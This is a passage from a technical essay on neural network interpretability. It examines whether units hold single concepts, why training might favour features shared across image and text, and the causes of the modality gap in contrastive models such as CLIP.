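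The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-unit activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced which earlier units drive a given unit and which later units use it, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most units had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One unit for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper acknowledges that some units are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they hold several unrelated concepts.

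The low number of modes is direct evidence on whether units pack unrelated concepts together, but the 92.2% sparsity is not. Sparse activation lets units hold several concepts with little interference, so a network full of packed units would be sparse too. Written descriptions of the units also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to distinguish from passages that activate a unit about Colorado.

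Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. A unit that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would not count as contributing two at once.

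*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published at the end of November, measured how many units each of 23 open models must keep active on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, including an expert that processes every token raised the share under Goodfire's own rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from tokens being sorted before they reached the units.

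These are fair objections to relying on one model, but they concern sparsity, not what each unit means. A model could use 286,000 units per token and each unit could still have a single function. The measurements don't fully support the title, and inneratom-ai says a test of the 90% figure is still to come.

The headline figures in this dispute all come from units that received only images or only typed text. Cammarata's image classifiers take only pixels, and the Qwen3-32B audit used only text. The other three studies also ran only text through language models, even where the model can accept pictures, as the larger versions of Gemma 3 can. A unit that represents one concept in text may represent an unrelated one in images, and these studies could not detect that. They do show that a strange-looking list of triggers is weak evidence that a unit combines unrelated concepts. This strengthens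 the case that CLIP's multimodal units each hold one concept, though each unit still needs to be tested separately.

### Telling merging from packing

Packing depends on when features occur, not on what they mean, so a close match in meaning is evidence of merging. If each unit packed one face with one name, both drawn at random from the same 1,000 people, the face and name would belong to the same person in about one unit in 1,000. A match is therefore convincing in a unit chosen in advance, but a search of 5,000 units should find about five by luck. The Spider-Man unit in CLIP is hard to explain by luck, because it responds to the costume, drawings, the printed word and Peter Parker, and all of these would have to match by chance.

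Similarity of category is much weaker evidence that a unit holds one concept. Two actresses are similar, but a single face can't belong to both, so they are excellent candidates for packing. Any unit in Kim and colleagues' sparse-coding network that paired one person's face with another's name may well be packed. Judgements of relatedness are also flexible, because an inventive reader can find a link between almost any two things. For example, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated until someone supplies the step in between.

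Measuring the downstream effect avoids some of that guesswork. Researchers can show the network the face, switch the unit off and record how the output changes, then repeat the test with the name. Switching the unit off should affect the same answers both times if it is merged, and different answers if it packs together unrelated concepts. Part of this evidence exists for the horse unit in GPT-J, which responds to pictures of horses and promotes words about them. GPT-J was frozen during training on images, so that training can't have packed a new feature into the unit, although the connecting layer could still have routed some unrelated image content to it.

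Researchers can also run such tests on small groups of units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They replaced every feed-forward unit outside a chosen set with its average activation and found that about 200 units preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, making the circuit about as compact as one built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made units look worse because they used the feed-forward block's outputs, after a matrix has mixed the units together, and circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

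The downstream test can also lead us to treat different concepts as one. The "John" unit has the same effect in two contexts, but it doesn't represent one person. A unit that promotes the word "spider" for both a photograph of Spider-Man and his typed name might likewise represent the word rather than the character.

The same direction can also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt optimised the direction to do this, so the result shows that it is possible, not that it is typical. It is still a good reason to test a unit at the activations that real images and texts produce, because an effect at ten times the normal maximum may belong to a different concept.

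How a unit changes as the model grows also helps show whether it holds one concept or several unrelated ones. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow versions stored only some of the features, and wider ones stored more until every feature had a direction. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones were stored at smaller widths. Even once every feature had a direction, the directions overlapped, but the overlap shrank as the width increased. If features share a unit because the model lacks room, they should therefore separate gradually as it grows, and those that separate should have no particular relation to each other.

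Cammarata reports a different pattern in image classifiers spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one unit for cars in general, while larger ones had separate units for specific kinds of car. The small network's unit grouped similar things instead of pairing cars with something unrelated.

Enlarging the network is a less decisive test for a unit that responds to both a person's face and their name. A larger network might split this unit into a face unit and a name unit because it no longer has to fit two unrelated concepts into one unit, or because it now has room to record whether the input was a face or a name as well as who the person is. Switching off each new unit in turn would help distinguish these explanations. If both units still affect the same answers about the person, the larger network has made a finer distinction within one concept.

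## Why would training favour a shared feature over separate ones?

A photograph of Spider-Man and his typed name require much of the same later computation. After either one, a network may have to retrieve Peter Parker, New York or the films. If both forms share a feature, the network needs fewer weights in later layers, and every example of either form helps train them. Both advantages can be calculated exactly in a very small network.

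### The weight cost of two cues

Most large networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training favours the solution with the smaller sum when two are equally accurate.

One example is a linear network with two layers of weights. A photograph of Spider-Man sets input 1 to 1, and his typed name sets input 2 to 1. Both must produce the same output, a vector of length 1.

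With separate units, the photograph activates one hidden unit through a weight $a$, and that unit's outgoing weights have length $1/a$. The squares of these two values add up to $a^2 + 1/a^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1$, where it equals 2. The typed name needs a second unit, which adds at least another 2, so the smallest possible total is 4.

With a shared unit, both inputs have a weight $a$ but there is only one set of outgoing weights:

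$$2a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2}$$

When two cues share a unit, the minimum sum of squared weights is $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.83. For $k$ cues, the minimum is $2k$ with separate units and $2\sqrt{k}$ with a shared one. A network that handles Spider-Man as a photograph, a drawing, a pictured word and a typed name would therefore have a minimum of 4 with a shared unit, instead of 8 with separate ones.

But later layers rarely need exactly the same thing from two forms. They may need the colour of the costume from a photograph and the spelling of the name from typed text. Suppose the two required outputs still have length 1, but the cosine between them is $c$. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) uses a known result that, for a given product of the two weight matrices, the minimum of half the sum of the squared weights is the nuclear norm of that product.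 The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

Here the product has one column for each required output, and its singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. The minimum cost is therefore

$$2\left(\sqrt{1+c} + \sqrt{1-c}\right)$$

| Cosine between the required outputs | Minimum cost | Saving over separate units |
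|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 3.39 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.86 | 3% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% |
| −1 | 2.83 | 29% |

The saving falls quickly as the outputs diverge. If half of each output (by squared length) is common to both forms and the other half is specific to its own form, the cosine is 0.5 and sharing saves only 3%. Saving weight is therefore a strong reason to merge two forms only when later layers treat them almost identically.

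The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights has two perpendicular hidden directions. Both cues activate the first equally, and it produces the part of the output they share. They activate the second with opposite signs, so it marks whether the input was a photograph or a name. At $c = 0.5$, the photograph's hidden activation is (0.78, 0.59) and the name's is (0.78, −0.59). As $c$ approaches 1, the activation along the second direction shrinks to zero. A network that merges the two forms can therefore still encode the modality, as long as later layers use it.

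At $c = -1$, the common part vanishes and only the difference remains. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes this case with the features "heads" and "tails", which lie at opposite ends of one axis. The reduction in weight size is as large as for identical outputs. So in a linear network, small weights show that two cues use the same axis, but the cues may have opposite effects.

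### Shared directions without shared units

This argument gives reason to expect shared directions, but much less reason to expect shared units. Rotating the hidden layer does not change the network's output or its training objective if the incoming and outgoing weights rotate with it. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the activations above into (0.13, 0.97) for the photograph and (0.97, 0.13) for the name, so anyone who checked one unit at a time would report an image unit and a text unit.

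In the special case where the photograph and the name have identical outputs, they produce the same hidden activation, so every active unit responds equally to both. But the activation may be spread over several units without increasing the loss, as in case A of the earlier table.

An elementwise nonlinearity such as the ReLU removes some of this freedom, because it acts on each unit separately. In the example with $c = 0.5$, it would set the −0.59 to zero and break the first solution. The rotated solution still works, since all its values are positive. A third arrangement, with one unit for both cues and one for each cue alone, has the same weight penalty of 3.86. The ReLU therefore makes the choice of units matter, but it doesn't favour a shared one. For opposite outputs, it also removes the reduction in penalty. Without bias terms, the penalty is the full 4, because one ReLU unit cannot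 push the output in opposite directions for two cues.

Kobayashi and colleagues point out that an attention layer in a transformer multiplies pairs of weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them, so the space between the matrices can be rotated without changing the layer's output. Feed-forward layers apply a nonlinearity at every unit, so individual multimodal units are more likely to be found there.

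Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) show in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* that weight decay in ReLU layers acts like a penalty on the length of each unit's outgoing weight vector, once its incoming weight vector is scaled to length 1. This tends to eliminate whole units and make the remaining ones serve several outputs. They trained networks with 150 hidden units on 50 examples, each with three outputs, generated by a five-unit network. Without weight decay, 130 units remained active, compared with 5 when it was applied, and those 5 were shared heavily between the outputs.

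However, that sharing is between outputs, whereas a multimodal unit is shared between kinds of input. Merging two units lowers the training objective under their theorem if the units serve different outputs and have nearly the same incoming weights. A unit that reads pixels and a unit that reads typed tokens have very different incoming weights, so the theorem does not apply to them. A ReLU can even keep such units separate. If a picture unit has a negative weight from the typed name, the name alone leaves it off, so examples of the name alone give it no gradient.

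Shared units are also weak evidence of a shared concept here. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) analyses the same penalty and finds that training on several tasks at once can produce very different solutions from training on each alone, even when the tasks are not similar.

### The preference for low-rank solutions

The number of directions a matrix uses is its rank, so a preference for few directions is a low-rank bias. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that when two weight matrices multiply directly, every local minimum under weight decay is also a local minimum under a nuclear-norm penalty, with rank limited to the maximum the matrices allow. They also prove that the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training, in the limit of very small steps. The low-rank bias therefore begins long before training ends. *Task-Driven Kernel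 Flows* (2026) also proves the equivalence for two-layer linear networks, using a different proof.

Analysis of a two-layer linear network shows that training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ removes every singular value below $\lambda$ and reduces the others by $\lambda$. If the outputs required for a photograph of Spider-Man and for his name have a cosine of 0.95, their common direction has a singular value of 1.40 and their difference has one of 0.22. Weight decay of 0.3 would remove the difference but keep the common direction, so the network would give the same output for the photograph and the name, with a small error on both.

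Weight decay makes separate units for identical outputs unstable in this network. It keeps changing the weights until the units' incoming and outgoing weights match in a way that those of separate units cannot. Without weight decay, a network that starts with separate units can keep them.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the rank of the matrix products in the attention layers of trained vision and language models. But it sometimes made language models worse, and using a different strength of weight decay for attention layers helped. Weight decay can apparently remove directions that a model needs, and some of those might distinguish between modalities.

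Other language models also use more directions than they need. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applied the nuclear-norm penalty directly to each weight matrix in models with 124 to 500 million parameters. At the same validation loss, these models could be compressed further than models trained with ordinary weight decay. They processed only text, so the result supports the general preference for low rank but does not show whether the remaining directions serve more than one modality.

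There are also doubts about how far the theory extends. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of this research, notes that the links between weight decay and low rank come from idealised settings. It also cites work suggesting that no simple measure of weight size fully explains which solutions training reaches.

A low-rank bias still allows separate features. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) trained two networks with weight decay on inputs that were nearly perpendicular to each other. Adding the two sets of weights produced one network that did both tasks as well as the originals. Raw image and text inputs may well be close to perpendicular when they first enter a shared layer. If so, two separate solutions can coexist there without interfering, and their only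 disadvantage is that weight decay penalises them more than a merged one.

### Learning from both sets of examples

Gradient descent can favour a shared feature even without weight decay, because a shared feature learns faster. Suppose all the weights in the illustrative network start close to zero and both cues need the same output. The outgoing weights of a shared unit receive a gradient from the photograph and another from the name. At first its weights grow in proportion to $e^{\sqrt{2}\,t}$, where $t$ is training time, compared with $e^t$ for separate units. By the time the separate weights have grown tenfold, the shared weights have grown 26-fold. The shared unit then removes most of the error, leaving little for the separate units to correct.

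*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses this race in larger networks. It uses linear networks with switches that open a route for each task, where a task maps one of $M$ input domains to one of $M$ output domains. If all the routes pass through one hidden layer, its weights receive gradients from all $M^2$ tasks, while the weights specific to each input domain receive gradients from only $M$. Routes used by more tasks learned faster, so the most widely shared routes came to dominate.

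The advantage of shared routes depended on how many combinations of input and output domains the network was trained on. With 10 input and 10 output domains, shared routes reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the combinations. The network then also handled combinations that were not in its training data. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with real images, using up to 100 transformations of handwritten digits as the input domains.

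Whether networks formed shared features also depended on their starting weights. Networks that started with large random weights learned every combination they were trained on, but they represented each domain separately and failed on new combinations. Large random weights already provide enough features to solve the task, so training hardly has to change the weights.

These experiments were close to a best case for sharing, because each input domain was a transformed copy of the same images, with the same information and nearly the same noise. Photographs and typed names differ in both information and noise.

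More examples should also make a feature more accurate. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared how different text models represent common English words and found closer agreement for more frequent words. The trend fits noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. If a shared feature could learn from equal numbers of equally useful pictures and texts, the same rule would give it about 29% less noise than a feature that learned from only one of them. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not combine pictures and texts.

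The closest test of pooling is *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which trained dozens of models in two languages on facts such as people's birthplaces. Internal activations and gradients for examples with the same answer were often more similar within a language than between languages, even though the model answered correctly in both. Models that separated the languages less tended to be better at carrying facts from one to the other. So sharing seems to let examples in one language help with the other, but having the same answer was not enough to produce sharing.

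### Differences in scale, content and noise

Sharing reduces the weight penalty less when one modality's inputs are much weaker. Suppose the typed name sets its input to 0.1 instead of 1. Its incoming weight must then be larger to produce the same output, whether or not the unit is shared. The penalty becomes 22 for separate units and 20.1 for a shared one, so the saving from sharing drops from 29% to 9%. A network that rescales its inputs before they reach the shared layers would recover most of the lost saving.

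Content that appears in only one modality sets a firmer limit on sharing. A photograph of Spider-Man can show the position of his arms, but his name cannot, so no feature can represent that position for both. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) used artificial pairs of modalities and varied how much of the information needed for a task was common to both. The more of it was unique to one modality, the lower the greatest similarity that the two encoders reached. A deeper encoder could compensate when the modalities expressed the same information differently, but it helped much less when the information itself differed. Because the encoders were trained separately and shared no weights, the experiment measures how much could be merged but does not test the pressure to merge it.

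Models that encode each modality separately and combine the results in a fusion network often end up ignoring a modality (modality collapse). *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the low-rank bias pushing features from different modalities onto the same units. If a useful feature of one modality shares a unit with noise from another, the fusion network cannot remove the noise without also losing the useful feature. The network then relies less and less on the modality that supplied the noise, including on its useful features.

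This is a form of packing, and it shows that a preference for fewer directions does not guarantee that features with the same meaning will share them. The paper gives a lower bound on how often features from different modalities collide. For $m$ encoders of equal size, the bound is $1 - 1/m$, or one half for two modalities. This is the chance that two features picked at random come from different modalities, so it does not depend on whether the features mean the same thing.

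Chaudhuri and colleagues address this by making the encoders' outputs more alike. One version trains the neglected encoder to imitate the stronger one. Another adds a small network that predicts which modality an encoding came from, and trains the encoders to make those predictions fail while still predicting the right label. According to their theory, this frees dimensions in which the fusion network can isolate the noise. The second method had the best results at the time on tests where a modality was missing, including one with hospital records. Merging what two modalities have in common may therefore help a network separate their noise.

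### When one modality learns first

The weight-penalty argument changes when both cues appear in every example, as with a video and its soundtrack. The network can then read either one or both. In the illustrative network, the weight penalty is 2 for reading a single cue but only 1.41 for reading both through a shared direction, because each cue then has to supply just half of the output. Weight decay therefore favours using both.

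Even when training favours a shared feature, the network may not learn it if one modality is easier to learn than the other. Gradients shrink as the error falls, so the network may remove most of the error using the easier modality before it has learned useful features for the other. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that this kind of failure can occur in a simplified network, where an encoder that would learn good features on its own has a substantial chance of learning poor ones when trained jointly. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves, also in a simplified setting, that joint training learns fewer features of each modality than separate training.

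*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) tested whether learning speed is responsible. The researchers trained models on pairs of different inputs, such as coloured and grey versions of handwritten digits, and measured how unevenly the models relied on the two. The average imbalance was about 0.3 for the digits and 0.4 for a dataset of hand gestures. When they made the two inputs identical, individual models could still favour one side, but the average imbalance fell to about zero, which rules out a built-in preference for one input position. The results are consistent with a difference in learning speed, although two different inputs also differ in content and noise.

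This kind of competition occurs only when both cues are present at once. If an example contains only a photograph, text can't remove the error on that example. A feature the network has already learned from text may then help it process the photograph, because the feature's outgoing connections already exist and the network only has to learn the incoming ones.

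## Why do image and text embeddings stay apart in contrastive models?

Sharing a feature across modalities saves weights and lets the network learn the feature from examples of each, but only where the modalities pass through the same layers. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, connected only by the training loss. The modality gap between image and text embeddings remains after training, even though the loss pulls each image towards its own caption.

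Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined this gap as the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the length of $g$ in CLIP was 0.82, compared with a distance of 1.41 between two perpendicular embeddings. The gap describes where embeddings lie, so it differs from the modality split, in which an SAE represents one concept with different features in images and text.

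### A loss that rewards matching without merging

CLIP trains with a loss called InfoNCE. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the model compares each image with all $N$ captions and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. The loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The full loss averages this over all images, and also over all captions, with each caption compared to every image. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. If the correct caption's similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another caption's, the correct caption is about 148 times as probable at $\tau = 0.01$, but only 5% more probable at $\tau = 1$. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, and the value falls from 0.07 to 0.01.

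Suppose we add the same vector $c$ to every text embedding, ignoring for now that embeddings must have length 1. Each similarity $x_i \cdot y_j$ grows by $x_i \cdot c$, which is the same for every caption, so it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{x_i \cdot (y_i + c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i \cdot (y_j + c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot c/\tau}\, e^{x_i \cdot y_i/\tau}}{e^{x_i \cdot c/\tau} \sum_j e^{x_i \cdot y_j/\tau}} = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i \cdot y_j/\tau}}$$

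When the model instead compares one caption with many images, $x_k \cdot c$ may differ from image to image. It cancels only if $(x_i - x_k) \cdot c = 0$ for every pair of images, meaning that $c$ is perpendicular to the variation among images. A shift by such a $c$ leaves the whole loss unchanged, so the model can match every photograph with its caption while keeping the image and text regions apart.

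The length requirement makes merging slightly better, but the advantage is tiny at low temperatures. The table compares two ways of placing two photographs and two names on a circle.

| | Merged | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man: photograph, name | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) |
| Horse: photograph, name | (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Similarity of a photograph to its own name | 1 | −0.28 |
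| Similarity of a photograph to the wrong name | −1 | −1 |
| Similarity of the two photographs | −1 | 0.28 |
| Loss at $\tau = 1$ | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Loss at $\tau = 0.01$ | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In the separated arrangement, the photograph of Spider-Man is more similar to the photograph of the horse than to his name. InfoNCE never compares two photographs, so their similarity doesn't add to the loss.

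Widening the gap in this example makes the model less confident, just as raising the temperature does. If the images sit at height $\gamma$ along the gap direction and the texts at $-\gamma$, every difference in similarity is multiplied by $1 - \gamma^2$, which is 0.36 here. The gap and the temperature $\tau$ affect the loss only through the ratio $(1 - \gamma^2)/\tau$. If CLIP's gap of 0.82 were a simple offset of this kind, it would shrink the differences by about 17%.

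### Narrow cones at the start of training

The gap between image and text embeddings exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that an encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. They proved that a random layer followed by a ReLU usually brings two inputs closer in direction, so the cone narrows with depth. The cone's direction depends on the random weights, so two encoders start with different cones even if they have the same design and process the same data.

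"Mind the Gap" tested how much the starting position matters by training two CLIP models from scratch at a temperature of 0.01. In one of them, the text embeddings were first rotated onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap from 1.19 to 0.04. During training, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated model and from 1.19 to 1.30 in the other. The starting position therefore affects the final gap, but training can produce a gap more than half as large even when the embeddings start close together.

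### Wrong matches and a falling temperature

Liang and colleagues also moved a trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings towards each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. They reproduced this with six simulated image-text pairs on a sphere. Two of the pairs were mismatched, so that each image lay closer to the other's caption than to its own. When they removed the mismatch, the advantage of the gap disappeared.

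The link between the gap and temperature explains this result. The contrastive loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, and a wider gap makes the model less confident.

Early in training, the model matches most images to the wrong text. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, proved that the gap between image and text embeddings grows at first when the embeddings start out randomly spread. When they trained CLIP from 100 random initializations, the gap grew within the first ten steps every time, by about 0.15 on average.

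Once most matches are right, making the model more confident lowers the loss further. Training can do this by closing the gap between image and text embeddings or by lowering the temperature, and the temperature changes much faster. As it falls, closing the gap reduces the loss less. Yaras and colleagues proved that the gap then shrinks no faster than $1/(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is training time. At that rate, halving the gap left after 10,000 steps would take until about step 450,000. The proof assumes that every image already matches its own caption by some margin, but the gap followed the predicted curve even in a CLIP model that still had many wrong matches.

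### Captions that leave out most of the picture

A photograph of Spider-Man may show a rooftop, rain and a crowd, while its caption mentions only Spider-Man. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) that this information imbalance is the main cause of the gap between image and text embeddings. The image doesn't determine which details the caption will mention, so the image encoder cannot place the image exactly where the caption will be. Once training has aligned matching pairs as closely as possible, it can reduce the loss further only by pushing non-matching pairs apart. Each of these pairs contains one image and one text, so the two modalities move apart.

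One experiment tested how the completeness of captions affects the gap between image and text embeddings. It used pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, and changed only how many of these attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it was large at the start, so starting with the embeddings in separate cones is not enough to produce a lasting gap. On real web images, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

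In a further experiment, Schrodi and colleagues trained a model on full captions and then continued training on captions cut to a quarter. The missing information made the right match less certain. The researchers let one version of the model adjust its temperature and kept it fixed in the other. Both versions ended up about equally uncertain, but the gap grew much more in the one with the fixed temperature. They suggest that the gap may even be useful, because a model can adjust its embeddings for each example, whereas one temperature applies to all of them.

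### Twin encoders that drift apart

A gap can form even between two image encoders, so differences between images and text cannot be the whole explanation. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and paired each of 2,048 photographs with itself. They also shifted the second encoder's embeddings to remove the initial gap. After training reduced the loss to zero, a linear classifier identified which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy. The means were only 0.06 apart by the researchers' measure, so two sets of embeddings can be perfectly separable even when their means nearly coincide.

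This rules out missing information and wrong captions, but not wrong matches early in training. The encoders had different random weights, so a photograph's two embeddings started apart. The initial loss was 4.83, worse than the 4.16 a model would get by giving all 64 candidates in the batch equal probability.

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed this difference as well. They gave two small vision transformers identical starting weights but let them train independently. Each input pair was two copies of the same handwritten digit, altered by random rotation, cropping and noise. They trained models at 14 fixed temperatures from 0.01 to 1.

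At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' mean embeddings were 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. The gap fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed about the same above that. At high temperatures, the classifier did no better than chance. A gap can therefore form even when both encoders have the same modality, design and starting weights. However, the random alterations gave each encoder some information the other lacked, so some matching errors may have been unavoidable.

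Mager and colleagues explain the role of temperature with an approximation of the loss at low $\tau$:

$$\ell_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the similarity between item $i$ from one encoder and item $j$ from the other. If the correct partner is the most similar, the loss is about zero. If an incorrect item is more similar than the correct one by 0.05, the loss is about 5 at a temperature of 0.01. An encoder that cannot correct the ranking can still halve this loss by halving all the differences in similarity, which it can do by packing its embeddings into a tight cluster away from the other encoder's.

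Their remedy, xNCE, swaps the image and text embeddings in some pairs before calculating the similarities, so that an image must also be distinguishable from other images. In the separated arrangement in the table, Spider-Man's photograph would then score 0.56 lower than the horse's photograph, which would add about 56 to the loss at a temperature of 0.01. Yaras and colleagues had proposed the same kind of swap, called "hard swapping".

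In the digit experiment, exchanging half the pairs reduced the gap from 0.75 to 0.09 at the lowest temperature. But it also made the digits harder to tell apart, lowering a linear classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 88.1%.

### Where the explanations conflict

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that the gap is zero when InfoNCE reaches its minimum, provided the encoders can place embeddings anywhere. They show that this still holds when each modality is confined to a cone. Their result is compatible with Mager and colleagues' claim that the loss causes the gap, because the proof describes an ideal solution, while Mager and colleagues describe encoders that keep making some errors. Even without errors, as in the toy example, the merged arrangement can be so slightly better that training barely moves the embeddings toward it.

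Yi and colleagues instead attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which each modality's embeddings use only some of the available dimensions. They prove that if images and texts collapse into different subspaces, the gap shrinks to the smallest angle between those subspaces. But the proof assumes that this angle is greater than zero, so it does not explain what stops training from rotating the subspaces into alignment.

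Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, dispute that collapse is the cause. In their simulations, a gap remained even when the embeddings initially varied equally in every direction. Their analysis of the gradient suggests how this happens. The loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the other images. The push is stronger than the pull for the texts nearest the images, and weaker for the farthest texts, which reduces how much the texts vary along the gap direction. The same happens to the images.

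Once neither modality varies along the gap direction and nearly every item is matched with its pair, the push and pull in that direction cancel. Training then aligns the pairs in every other direction and leaves a constant, perpendicular offset between the modalities, which doesn't affect the InfoNCE loss. On this account, training removes the variation in at least one direction, so some of the collapse in trained models may result from the same process that preserves the gap.

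The exact cancellation is derived without the requirement that embeddings have length 1. Yaras and colleagues include this requirement and find that the gap closes very slowly instead of staying constant. The two predictions are hard to tell apart in a training run of realistic length.

Most of these causes can operate in the same model. Random cones create a gap, early wrong matches can widen it, and a falling temperature weakens the training pressure to close it. Incomplete captions make some errors permanent, so part of the gap remains useful. Researchers mainly disagree about which cause matters most. Most controlled experiments used digits or a few thousand photographs. They show what can produce a gap, but not how much each cause contributes in CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs.

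The gap also depends on the number of embedding dimensions. When Fahim and colleagues trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings, the gap closed. When they fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model with a new output layer, the gap was 0.10 with 32 dimensions, 0.31 with 64 and 0.66 with 128.

### What happens when training closes the gap

Comparing existing models is a poor way to find out whether the gap does harm. Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 contrastive models and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better, if anything. But performance was more closely related to factors such as model size, and after controlling for these factors, they found that larger gaps were associated with worse performance.

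Experiments that change the gap within one model are more informative. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs in several ways. One version added loss terms proposed by Fahim and colleagues, which pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings more evenly over the sphere. The table shows the resulting gap, how often the model ranked the right caption first, and how often it classified ImageNet photographs correctly without training on that task (zero-shot classification).

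| Training method | Gap | Right caption first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs exchanged | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 5% exchanged | 0.08 | 75.7% | 50.7% |
| xNCE, 50% exchanged | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |
| Fahim and colleagues' extra terms | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |

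Exchanging only 1% of pairs removed most of the gap without harming retrieval, so CLIP can match images with captions without a large gap. The gain on ImageNet is weaker evidence of a benefit, because the xNCE models started at a temperature of 0.02 and the baseline at 0.01. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how well a model will classify images, since two methods with the same gap of 0.12 differed by more than ten points on ImageNet.

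Fahim and colleagues reported that their extra loss terms improved zero-shot classification on average. But they had replaced CLIP's output layer with a smaller, randomly initialized one, and their baseline classified only 13% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The extra terms may help a weakened model like this one but harm a stronger one.

Raising the temperature closes the gap but also changes what the model learns. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that a low temperature favours telling individual items apart, while a higher one favours grouping them by meaning. In Mager and colleagues' experiment, the highest temperature raised a linear classifier's average precision at detecting the objects in a photograph from 18% to 70%, but made retrieval much worse.

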